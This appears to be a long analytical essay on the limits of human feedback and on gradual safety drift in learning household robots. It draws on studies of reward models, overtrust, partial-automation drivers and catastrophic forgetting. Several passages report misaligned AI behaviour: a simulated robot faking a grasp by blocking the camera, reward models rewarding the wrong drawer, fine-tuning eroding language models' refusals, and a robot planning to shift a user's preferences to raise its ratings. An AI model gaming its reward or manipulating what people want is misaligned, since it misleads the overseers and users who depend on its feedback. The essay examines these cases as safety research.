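1. A robot that learns from feedback comes to behave in the ways that feedback rewards.
2. Feedback reflects what people notice and what they like.
3. People neither notice nor dislike some hazards until someone gets hurt.
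4. So a robot can follow people's feedback well and still be unsafe.

The conclusion is only that people's approval is not enough to show that a robot trained on feedback is safe. Many such robots may still be perfectly safe. However, all three premises need some correction, and some of the corrections make the problem worse.

### Two hundred clean passes

Take an invented example. The kitchen robot starts to pass people faster, because that gets the table cleared sooner. Each fast pass carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision. The chance that a family sees 200 fast passes without a collision is

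$$0.9999^{200} \approx 0.98.$$

Nearly every family would therefore see only that the robot had become quicker. They would probably praise it, and their praise would accurately reflect everything they had seen.

If each pass has a risk $p$ of a collision, the chance of 200 clean passes is $(1-p)^{200}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%. After 200 clean passes, the family can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below that level, which is 150 times the true figure. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean passes, or four years at 20 a day. Meanwhile, a manufacturer with robots in 10,000 such kitchens would have 200,000 fast passes and about 20 collisions a day. If each update rewarded a slightly faster pass, the risk could grow while the praise continued.

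A collision would presumably earn the robot a terrible rating, but the rating would have to be extraordinarily bad to change what the robot learns. Suppose people score a fast pass at 1 and a slow pass at 0.8, and slow passes never end in a collision. A robot that maximizes its average score will keep passing fast unless a collision scores below about −2,000, because only then does

$$0.9999 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times c$$

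fall below 0.8, where $c$ is the score for a collision. No ordinary rating scale goes that low. If operators can mark each attempt only as a success or a failure, as they did with the fleet of 96 robots, the fast pass has a success rate of 99.99%.

People also tend to discount rare events when they learn about them from experience. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, summarize earlier experiments in which people gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learned them by trial. According to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learn from experience consistently underweight events with less than a 20% chance. Maria might therefore worry more about a leaflet that says "1 in 10,000" than about the robot she has lived with for a year. More experience may not help, because people often rely on a few recent or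 memorable episodes. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* makes this point about doctors who prescribe risky drugs.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found something similar among people who delegate work to software agents. They rated failures they had experienced as less severe than failures they only thought plausible, and were more willing to delegate again. The failures people experience may simply be the milder ones. The result also concerns software, which can't physically knock a person over as a robot can.

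The manufacturer could discover the problem without anyone's ratings by counting collisions across the fleet, provided the robots record them. But it could do this only after the robots had begun to hit people. Asking people to review recordings would be much slower. In an early project that DeepMind (2017) described, a person had to review only about 0.1% of a simulated agent's behaviour. At that rate, someone who watched randomly chosen passes would see one collision for every ten million passes the robots made. A system can do better by showing people the cases it is least certain about, but it is unlikely to be uncertain about a movement that has always gone well.

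### Behaviour that only looks right

The same project, a collaboration with OpenAI, produced a well-known example of feedback going wrong. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot instead held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp from that one camera angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

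Since then, many engineers have replaced the human watcher with a *reward model*, a neural network that scores a video of the robot against its instructions. A reward model can score far more attempts than a person can, but a robot trained on it learns to do what the model scores highly, which may not be what people would reward. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. It gave five out of five to a robot that was supposed to put an object on a towel but was still holding it in the air at the end. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores earned higher and higher scores without ever completing its task.

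An engineer who checked whether the robot was succeeding would catch a failure that complete. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that such a check would miss. They trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer, and then ran the resulting policies on a real arm. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. These were the results, with 120 real trials in each row:

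| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer looks effective if one counts only the successes. The reward model also passed the usual accuracy test: given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy in simulation, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This weakness barely showed in the average because most of the other failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

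According to Luo and colleagues, this happened because training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Most of the robot's early attempts accomplished nothing and scored low, so opening any drawer was an improvement. The researchers largely removed the problem by scoring each attempt on images altered to show every object the instruction didn't mention in its original place. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the middle drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening another in 10.8%, an error that is harmless in a laboratory but may expose knives in a kitchen.

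Reward models can also overlook dangers that people see at once. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human evaluators who had watched real robots. When the task was to pick up and place an object, the models agreed with people on which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid and set it down without hitting a bowl. All three models gave high scores even though the lid hit the bowl. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, since dangerous ones are costly to collect and researchers often filter failures out of their data. In such cases people notice the hazard and dislike it, but the robot's training loses that information.

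### When the robot has no feature for the danger

A robot can learn the wrong lesson even from a clear correction. Suppose Maria's brother pushes the gripper away from her arm because the cup in it is scalding hot. The robot describes its movements by their speed and their distance from people, and has no feature for heat. Its learning rule can only change the weights on these features, so it puts more weight on distance. It then keeps iced water as far from Maria as hot tea, and it still hasn't learned to wait before putting a hot mug into someone's hand.

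*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot in a similar position. A person pushes its arm to keep it away from her, but distance from people is not among its features, so an ordinary learning method concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table. The proposed remedy is for the robot to learn less from a push that makes little sense to it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended this to demonstrations. In terms of rewards, their model of a person's action $u$ is

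$$P(u \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_w(u)},$$

where $R_w(u)$ is the reward for the action if the person's preferences have the weights $w$. The number $\beta$ says how closely people's actions follow those preferences. At $\beta = 0$, they act at random. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the push sensible, a high $\beta$ fits best. If the push looks like wasted effort whatever the weights are, a $\beta$ near zero fits best, and the robot barely changes its behaviour.

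This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn the right one. It also fails when an existing feature explains the push fairly well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to matter more for robots that can represent more kinds of preference. The scalding cup is probably such a case, because a wish for more distance explains the brother's push perfectly, and the robot would have no evidence that it was missing anything.

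An engineer can add a heat sensor and a feature for temperature, but people may still neglect a feature the robot has. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for neglect in the demonstrations. If someone shows the robot how to carry a cup and always keeps it upright, the cup's angle hardly varies between demonstrations. If the cup's distance from people varies widely, the person may not care about distance, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about distance. The robot can't tell which, so it says what it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

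Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers had told them to keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. On average, their additional demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot named the goal that earlier teaching had neglected. The improvement was small, but everyone already knew that the robot should stay away from people, so the comparison shows that knowing about a hazard was not enough to teach the robot about it.

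In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asked people to choose between two movements, and again learned more when it told them what to look at. But in simulations where people had neglected only one feature, performance rose at first and then declined, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the others.

In the follow-up, the researchers showed people simulated movements because running arbitrary ones on a real robot would be unsafe. If they had blocked the unsafe movements instead, people would have seen only acceptable behaviour, and the robot would have learned little about what people reject. Simulation is a reasonable solution as long as it includes the hazard in question. Both methods also require the neglected feature to be on the robot's list already. They can help a robot learn to keep a knife away from a cat, which the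 researchers tried on a real arm, but they would not discover that heat matters if heat were missing from the list.

### Relaxed people and shorter distances

When people do attend to safety, they may convey how safe they feel. Pandey and colleagues' index, described earlier, adjusts a measure of distance to each person through the exponent $\rho$, which is lower for people who tolerate closeness. To see what would happen if a robot used it, one can solve the formula for distance:

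$$d = b + D_{\min} + (D_{\max} - D_{\min}) \times \text{index}^{1/\rho}.$$

In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, $\rho$ averaged 0.97 for people who stood by and 0.29 for people whom the robot carried. Suppose a robot has to keep the index at 0.5 while it approaches someone at 0.75 metres per second, with the same braking distance and limits as before. It would stay 2.3 metres away if the person's $\rho$ were 0.97 and 1.0 metre away if it were 0.29. These distances exceed the braking distance plus the fixed minimum by 1.6 and 0.3 metres, which the robot would cover in 2.1 and 0.4 seconds.

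The robot's brakes work no better when the person in front of it is relaxed. The spare distance protects people if the sensors detect someone late, the floor is wet or the person steps backwards without looking, and a calm person is just as exposed to these risks. Shortening the distance is therefore safe only if the fixed minimum already allows for them. A nervous person's $\rho$ doesn't create this danger, because it only makes the robot stay farther away.

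A low $\rho$ may not mean that a person feels safe. The people whom the robot carried had a lower $\rho$ than the bystanders, but they also felt less safe, rating their general safety 4.23 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.46 for the bystanders. This is probably because the robot had to come close to the people it was going to carry. The formula predicts very low ratings at such short distances, so only a low $\rho$ can make it fit middling ones. A robot programmed to come closer to people with a low $\rho$ would therefore come closest to those who felt least safe.

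The index and the ratings also conflict on the effect of repetition. The finding that participants who were carried came to feel less safe is based on the fitted index, which fell from 0.88 in the first trial to 0.83 in the second. But their average rating of the robot's approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5.

### People who gave no feedback, and people who disagree

Maria's brother likes quick handovers and doesn't mind the robot's arm passing 30 centimetres from his face. His ratings don't show whether that is safe for a visitor's toddler, whose head is at the height of the gripper. The visitor has never rated the robot, and the toddler is too young to. A separate model for each person would help only if the robot recognised that the child was not part of the family and had not learned its default behaviour towards strangers from the family's feedback.

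Even one person's feedback can be contradictory and change over time, as Andriella and colleagues note, and two people may want opposite things. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, consider a robot that tests older people for frailty, partly by asking them to stand in positions that challenge their balance. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it when the patient does not. The robot gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, and other arguments can support or attack it. For an option that starts at 0.5, let $E$ be the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. Its final strength is then

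$$0.5 \pm 0.5 \times \frac{E^2}{1+E^2},$$

with a plus sign if $E$ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative.

In their example, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating tests and the patient, who is short of time, gives one against. Each argument has a strength of 0.5, so $E$ for repeating is 0.5, and repeating scores 0.60 against 0.40 for not repeating. Then the patient loses her balance, and the robot adds the risk of a fall as an argument against repeating, with a strength of 0.6. Now $E$ is −0.1, and not repeating scores higher, at 0.505 to 0.495.

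That is the cautious decision, but only just. By the same formula, one more argument from the caregiver with a strength of 0.5 would make the robot repeat the test, by 0.57 to 0.43. One of the arguments available to the caregiver is that the patient may be in poor condition, which the system counts in favour of repeating. Civit and colleagues worked through every combination of arguments for a caregiver who wants to repeat a test and a patient who doesn't. In 11.7% of the combinations that included a detected risk of falling, the robot chose to repeat it. (This is a share of possible combinations, and says nothing about how often they would occur in a clinic.)

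With this method, anyone can trace why the robot decided as it did, and its designers can make it more cautious by raising the starting strength of the fall risk. But as long as the risk is one argument among others, enough opposing preferences may outweigh it. If avoiding a fall is a safety requirement, that requirement has to rule out repeating the test before the robot weighs anyone's preferences.

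### When feedback is good evidence about safety

Defenders of feedback can rightly reply that people miss only some hazards, and that they notice others that engineers miss. In *Robots in the City* (2026), 25 people judged how safe various streets would be with robots in them, and 15 explained what had mattered most to them. One said that a robot on a very narrow road seemed to block the way. Another had seen on YouTube how a humanoid moves when it falls, "like a seizure", and worried about being near one. Ken Goldberg's warning about humanoids was much the same.

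People can also supply what a written reward leaves out. OpenAI reports that training on human feedback sometimes worked better than training on the usual reward, because the people giving feedback shaped the goal better than the person who wrote the reward. DeepMind described a person's ability to spot and correct unwanted behaviour as a crucial part of any safety system. An engineer who ignored complaints because the robot met its written requirements would make a serious mistake, since those requirements may leave out a hazard such as hot tea.

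An objection is usually much stronger evidence about safety than silence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of a robot's new behaviours is hazardous, and that people object to half of the hazardous ones and 5% of the safe ones. An objection then raises the probability of a hazard from 10% to 53%, while silence lowers it only to about 5.5%. A robot that treats the two as equally strong evidence will give silence too much weight. Praise is also weak evidence of safety when the person couldn't have noticed the hazard.

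A lack of objections is stronger evidence of safety when the hazard gives warning. If the fast passes described earlier produce 100 near misses for every collision, each close enough to make someone jump, then about one pass in 100 is a near miss, and a family has an 87% chance of experiencing at least one in 200 passes. A family that saw all 200 and was never startled would have real evidence that the robot was safer than this. However, the people at risk would have to be the ones giving the feedback, they would have to be able to object, and the robot would need a way to represent what startled them.

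Other hazards have no visible signs before an accident. If a screw in the gripper is slowly working loose, the robot will still carry cups well and get good ratings until it drops one.

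## How repeated adaptation can drift away from safety

Learning can make a robot less safe when many small updates, each harmless or even welcome, add up to behaviour that nobody would have accepted at the start.

### What counts as drift

Safety drift is a gradual loss of safety over successive updates. To define it exactly, let $v_\tau$ be the share of movements in ordinary use in which version $\tau$ of the robot breaks a safety requirement, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share its makers accept. The robot has drifted out of safety by version $n$ if

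$$v_0 \le \varepsilon, \qquad v_n > \varepsilon, \qquad v_\tau - v_{\tau-1} < \delta \ \text{ for every update } \tau,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest rise that a check on a single update could detect. The last condition gives "gradual" a definite meaning, which is that no update looks bad by itself.

Suppose the kitchen robot must stay at least half a metre from people while it carries a knife, and its makers accept at most one breach in 10,000 passes. The first version averages 0.2 breaches per 10,000 passes, and each update adds 0.1. The ninth update takes the robot over the limit, but an engineer who compared each version only with the one before would have seen nine negligible changes.

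A robot whose reward never counted heat might hand people scalding mugs from its first day. That robot has not drifted, because it never met the safety requirement. If a single bad update makes a robot ignore the half-metre limit overnight, that is a sudden fault, and a test before and after the update should find it. If the robot used to pass Maria at 1.3 metres and now passes her at 1 metre, its behaviour has changed but is still within the limit, although it could breach the limit if the trend continued.

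A wrong reward can also cause drift. The robot that learns to pass people faster and faster has a reward that leaves out rare collisions. Its early versions were safe because they had not yet learned to exploit the omission. Restoring an old version would help only temporarily, because the robot would learn the same behavior again unless somebody corrected the reward.

### Growing trust and shrinking supervision

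People who trust a robot may stop watching it. Suppose that 2 of every 100 actions are unsafe, that a person watches a share of the actions equal to one minus their trust, and that they correct every unsafe action they see. These numbers are invented, but they show what the robot's software would record:

| Trust | Share of actions watched | Unsafe actions corrected, per 100 | Unsafe actions missed, per 100 |
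|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Corrections fall to a sixth of their original rate although the robot has not improved. A learner that treats silence as approval would estimate that only 0.2% of its actions are unsafe, when the true figure is still 2%. At a trust of 0.9, the share of unsafe actions could rise from 2% to 12% before people corrected the robot as often as they did at first.

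Some methods do treat silence in roughly this way. *MILE* (2025) describes one that penalises the robot where people intervened and gives zero reward everywhere else, so an unsafe action that nobody sees goes unpenalised. If the penalty is 1, the average penalty for an unsafe action is 0.6 at a trust of 0.4, and 0.1 at a trust of 0.9. Suppose the designer also rewards speed, and a risky shortcut earns 0.3 for the time it saves. The shortcut lowers the robot's total reward on average while the person is wary, but raises it once they relax. The reward then favours less safe behaviour, and the robot also overestimates how safe it is.

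A designer could fix the estimate by dividing the corrections by the share of actions watched, since 0.2 divided by 0.1 gives the true value of 2. *MILE* takes a related approach by modeling when people intervene. But the robot then has to know how much people watch, and methods that learn from corrections often take this for granted. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that these methods assume people know when to step in, though supervisors may be inattentive.

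Trust can also reinforce itself when people watch a robot less and miss its failures. In Guo and Yang's trust model, with weights of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, someone who saw every action of this robot would settle at a trust of 0.96. If they watch only a share of actions equal to one minus their trust, and count every unwatched action as a success, their trust climbs towards 1 and their supervision shrinks towards zero. The model gives the same result even when 40% of the actions are unsafe, which is unrealistic because people discover some failures afterwards, such as broken glass on the floor. The loop is more plausible for hazards that leave no trace, such as a knife that passes too close to someone's back.

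### Experiments on excessive trust

The best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots simulated a fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people first followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and half of them saw it guide badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a badly performing robot went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot when it pointed away from the marked exit they had entered through.

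Forty-two volunteers took part, including those in follow-up tests. In some of the follow-up tests, an experimenter told people the robot had broken down, and they still followed it later. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave through the safe door they had come in by.

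The participants may have followed the robot because they sensed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or believed they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists these among the researchers' own suggestions. Each would make people follow a robot they didn't trust.

One of the mock-fire researchers, Alan Wagner, later helped to run an online experiment that had a very different result. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 people in a simulated office, about 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot guided them to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a pointless figure of eight. When the alarm sounded, they had 40 seconds to get out. Either one robot led the way or a series of stationary robots pointed it out, and in half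 the conditions a crowd ran in the opposite direction. These are the shares of people who followed the robots:

| Emergency | After good guidance | After poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd goes the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd goes the other way | 2% | 3% |

Here an earlier mistake usually made people less willing to follow. On average, though, the crowd and whether a robot led the way or only pointed both made a bigger difference than the mistake. Smoke, a physical robot or the presence of an experimenter may explain why the volunteers in the building behaved differently. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that simulated results need support from real-world experiments. Outside his own group's research, he knew of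 only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot, and that robot influenced about 12% of people to follow it. So the mock fire doesn't show that people generally obey faulty robots.

People can defer to a robot even without an emergency or time pressure. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants considered a family healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. They tended to follow the robot, and many were still likely to do so even when they suspected a malfunction.

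All of these experiments measured decisions at one moment, but drift depends on how supervision changes over weeks. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three days in a row.

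Average trust in the robot rose from 5.0 out of 10 before the trip to 7.8 after the third week, while checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. The imaginary cat died for 58.2% of participants. Before the trip, participants who saw a video of the robot failing had an average trust of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed. A week later, the two groups' trust differed by only 0.8 points, and the difference in cat deaths was not significant. A warning at the start may therefore lose its effect quickly once the robot appears to work.

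These data allow a rough check of the rule that people watch a share of the time equal to one minus their trust. Participants began the first week with a trust of 5.0 out of 10, so the rule predicts checks on 50% of days, and they checked on 46%. They began the third week at 7.5, so the rule predicts 25%, but they checked on 33%. Supervision fell as trust rose, though less steeply than in the invented example, and some of the fall may have come from boredom with the drive.

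Studies of cars provide better evidence, because the drivers were on real roads. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed 29 people who drove a Volvo for four weeks. Two groups were more likely to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel in the second half of the study than in the first. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, reports that the third group was highly distracted throughout, for more than 30% of the time it used the system. That group did a lot of motorway driving, where such systems work best. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as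 they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of the same system, in which drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention over a month.

Drivers also learned how to satisfy the system that monitored them. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The car inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel, and gave progressively stronger warnings if it detected none. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers looked away from the road more but had learned to nudge the wheel in time, so the fall in escalations, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive. The sensor also made the opposite error, since drivers had at least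 one hand on the wheel during about half of the warnings. A kitchen robot that estimated supervision from a similar sign could be just as wrong.

Even people who are watching a robot tend to correct the wrong things. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and they mostly intervened when its progress stalled. Novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) likewise relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, to decide when to intervene. People may therefore correct a robot that hesitates before passing a toddler more often than one that hurries past.

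There is thus good evidence that people supervise partly automated cars less over time, and some evidence that they do the same with robots. None of these experiments followed the whole process, in which people trust a robot more, fail to correct it, and it learns unsafe behaviour as a result. The cars did not learn from their drivers, and the cat feeder was hypothetical.

### Situations that earlier tests did not cover

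An update changes the situations a robot gets into as well as what it does in them. Suppose the family praises the kitchen robot for clearing the table quickly, and it begins to clear while people are still eating. It now has to work around people reaching for food and children climbing off chairs, but it learned to be quick from praise given on evenings when the room was empty.

Old test results can become outdated in the same way. Suppose engineers tested the robot at 0.75 metres per second, when it needed about 0.28 metres to brake. A child-sized test dummy appeared 0.8 metres ahead, and the robot passed the test by stopping just over half a metre away. Later updates gradually raise its speed to 1 metre per second. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the robot now needs 0.5 metres to brake and would stop only 0.3 metres from the dummy. The original result was correct,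 but it doesn't apply at the new speed.

People can also take a robot into new situations themselves. Ullrich and colleagues argue that as good experiences accumulate, users come to rely on a machine in conditions it was not built for, as when a driver uses an autopilot on a winding mountain road. Each success in the kitchen might encourage Maria's brother to give the robot a harder job, until he hands it a pan of hot oil. The robot would then be more dangerous even if its policy had not changed since delivery.

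Real robots fail in unfamiliar situations, which is the problem DAgger and its successors address. Nguyen and colleagues note that a policy that never changes can also get worse, because rooms, tasks and users change and the robot's sensors and joints wear, so freezing a robot's policy after delivery does not remove the problem. But the claim that repeated adaptation to feedback leads household robots into situations where they are less safe is still only an argument. The fleet experiments that could have tested it reported how often robots finished their tasks.

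### Updates that overwrite safe behaviour

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. Training on a new task changes whichever weights reduce the error on that task, including some that older behaviour depends on, and nothing in the new data restores them. Researchers call the resulting loss of older behaviour *catastrophic forgetting*. The clearest evidence that it can affect safety comes from language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Researchers measure how far a model has lost this behaviour by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests it complies with.

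Harmless training data alone can raise the attack success rate. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two models on 3,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. The rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for a LLaMA model.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared ordinary data with data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, an older language model, to refuse harmful requests and then taught it one of three new tasks. They also tried several remedies, including one that replays old safety examples during the new training. The table shows the attack success rates:

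| New task | Ordinary data | 10% harmful data | Ordinary data, with replay | 10% harmful data, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 66.0% | 76.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Writing code | 46.4% | 86.9% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Training on harmful examples made the model unsafe whatever the task. With ordinary data, the damage to safety depended heavily on the task. Learning to judge reviews did little damage, while school maths did the most of the three tasks, even though the subject sounds harmless.

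The replay method keeps a small store of dangerous requests $x$, together with the raw outputs $z$ that the model gave before the new training. It then minimizes

$$\text{error on the new task} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's present output and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old behaviour counts. The store needed only 250 examples for the maths task, one for every 20 new ones. That such a small reminder worked so well supports the view that ordinary training had made the model forget. It also made the model overcautious. After training on the partly harmful data, the model refused 9% to 16% of requests that sounded dangerous but were not, compared with about 1% without replay.

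To find which harmless examples weaken safety most, Bach and colleagues ranked them by *gradient*, which measures how strongly each one pushes the weights to change. Training on the 20% with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate to 18.4% for Qwen and 15.1% for LLaMA, while training on examples from the middle of the range raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%. Large gradients often came from tasks that required very short answers, unlike the long ones the models normally gave. A robot's designers might therefore need to check how much a piece of feedback changes the model, as well as whether its content seems safe.

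The same researchers draw on earlier work that describes safe models as lying in a basin, a region of possible weights with sharp edges. Small changes hardly affect safety inside the basin, but safety collapses at the edge. If robot policies behave like this, many small updates could leave every test result unchanged until one more update of the same size made the robot unsafe, so regular testing would give little warning. The failure would count as a sudden fault under the definition used here, even though its cause had built up gradually.

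Training a model on deliberately harmful data can also make it harmful on unrelated subjects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles images and text, on 1,500 examples of racist remarks about photographs of faces. They then asked it about unrelated everyday photographs, and another model scored the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose from 1.37 to 70.71. On questions without images it was 41.19, so a text-only test would have missed much of the damage. They report a score of 39.12 when only a tenth of the data was harmful, but they give the same figure and margin of error for a different condition, so one of the two may be a mistake.

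The results on ordinary data matter more for household robots, because few families would train a robot on a collection of racist remarks. A vision-language-action model is a similar network, and developers adapt it in similar ways, so it could plausibly lose earlier behaviour too. Li and colleagues' simulated household robots kept their ordinary skills better when the training included ordinary demonstrations, which suggests that robot policies do lose earlier skills.

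But the attack success rate measures what a model will say or write. Keeping half a metre from a person is a different kind of behaviour, and none of these experiments shows how quickly a robot would lose it. Further training can make a policy forget to keep its distance only if the policy had learned to do so, and it cannot erase a limit that a separate, fixed program enforces. Ordinary updates are therefore proven to weaken safe behaviour in language models and likely to weaken it in robots, but the size of the effect in robots is unknown.

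### When the person changes

A robot can also drift because it follows someone faithfully while that person changes. Suppose the robot starts from Maria's stored distance of 1.3 metres. Each week she gets used to passes that are 5% closer, and the robot updates the stored figure to match. After $n$ weeks the distance is

$$1.3 \times 0.95^n \text{ metres}.$$

It falls below half a metre in week 19. The largest weekly change is 6.5 centimetres and the last is under 3, so Maria would probably never notice any of them. The robot always does what she currently accepts, but she is no better protected from a collision than at the start.

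It is less clear than the example suggests whether people get used to robots in this way. In Pandey and colleagues' evacuation experiment, people's ratings and the fitted safety index supported opposite conclusions. Andriella and colleagues cite a longer study in which participants tended to trust a robot more in later sessions. But trusting a robot more does not necessarily mean tolerating it at closer range, and neither study let the robot move closer as people relaxed.

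The robot may also cause the change in preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat this as a general problem for AI systems that learn from people. Most methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let them vary over time, so that the system may be maximizing

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t),$$

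where $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at step $t$, and the system's action $a_t$ can affect what they will be at the next step. It can then increase the total either by doing what the person wants or by changing what they want.

Suppose Maria rates a slow pass at 0.8 and a fast one at 0.5, but each fast pass makes her rate the next one 0.05 higher, up to a limit of 0.95. A robot that considers only its next rating will always pass slowly, but one that plans 100 passes ahead will pass fast from the start. Compared with passing slowly, it loses points on the first six passes, catches up by the fifteenth, and gains 0.15 on every pass after that. It changes Maria's preferences, though nobody told it to, because her later ratings count as much as her earlier ones.

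It is hard to say which of Maria's preferences the robot should have followed. Her later self sincerely likes fast passes, and people often come to enjoy things they disliked at first. A robot that could follow only her original preferences would have to ignore even a change of mind it did not cause. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and found that each either left room for unwanted influence or was too cautious. The question is easier for safety, because a fast pass carries the same physical risk before and after Maria's preferences change.

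Robots can influence what people choose in the moment. In an experiment described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, people chose among toy bricks of different values. One brick in view had the highest possible value, but when a humanoid robot pointed to a brick they could not see, people took that one instead in around 30% of cases, perhaps out of trust or kindness. This is far from a lasting change in preferences. The idea that household robots would reshape people's sense of a comfortable distance or speed remains an argument, supported by theory and by some signs that trust grows with time.

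### Long-term evidence, and how to look for drift

The longest field studies described here, both on driving, lasted about a month and included 29 and 14 people. They recorded how drivers changed, but the cars did not learn from the drivers. The robot fleets described earlier did learn, but they were supervised by trained operators rather than families, who might get bored. The supervision example assumes that people who guide a robot's learning become less engaged over time, but Andriella and colleagues say it remains unclear whether they do.

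Nguyen and colleagues surveyed research on humanoids that keep learning and found no standard way to evaluate them while conditions keep changing. They also found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of abilities that safety depends on. They propose judging a robot by its whole history of updates, using four measures: how fast it adapts, how much it forgets, how much of a burden each adaptation is while it is under way, and how often safety gets worse. They add that some forgetting is useful because a robot in a changing home has to give up habits that no longer fit.

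To detect drift, a study would have to put every version of the robot through the same safety tests and compare it with both the original and the previous version. Comparing with the original can require far less data, because small changes add up over successive updates. In the knife example, each update raised the breach rate by 0.1 per 10,000 passes. Researchers would need roughly 4 million passes by each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the difference between the original and the ninth update with the same chance of detection, they would need about 126,000 passes by each.

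At 20 passes a day, one household would take 17 years to complete 126,000 passes. A manufacturer could pool data from a thousand homes and finish in a week, but only if all the robots ran the same version, which personalised robots do not. Researchers would therefore have to record quantities that vary on every pass, such as the smallest distance, the speed and the force of any contact. A steady fall in distance shows up long before the first collision.

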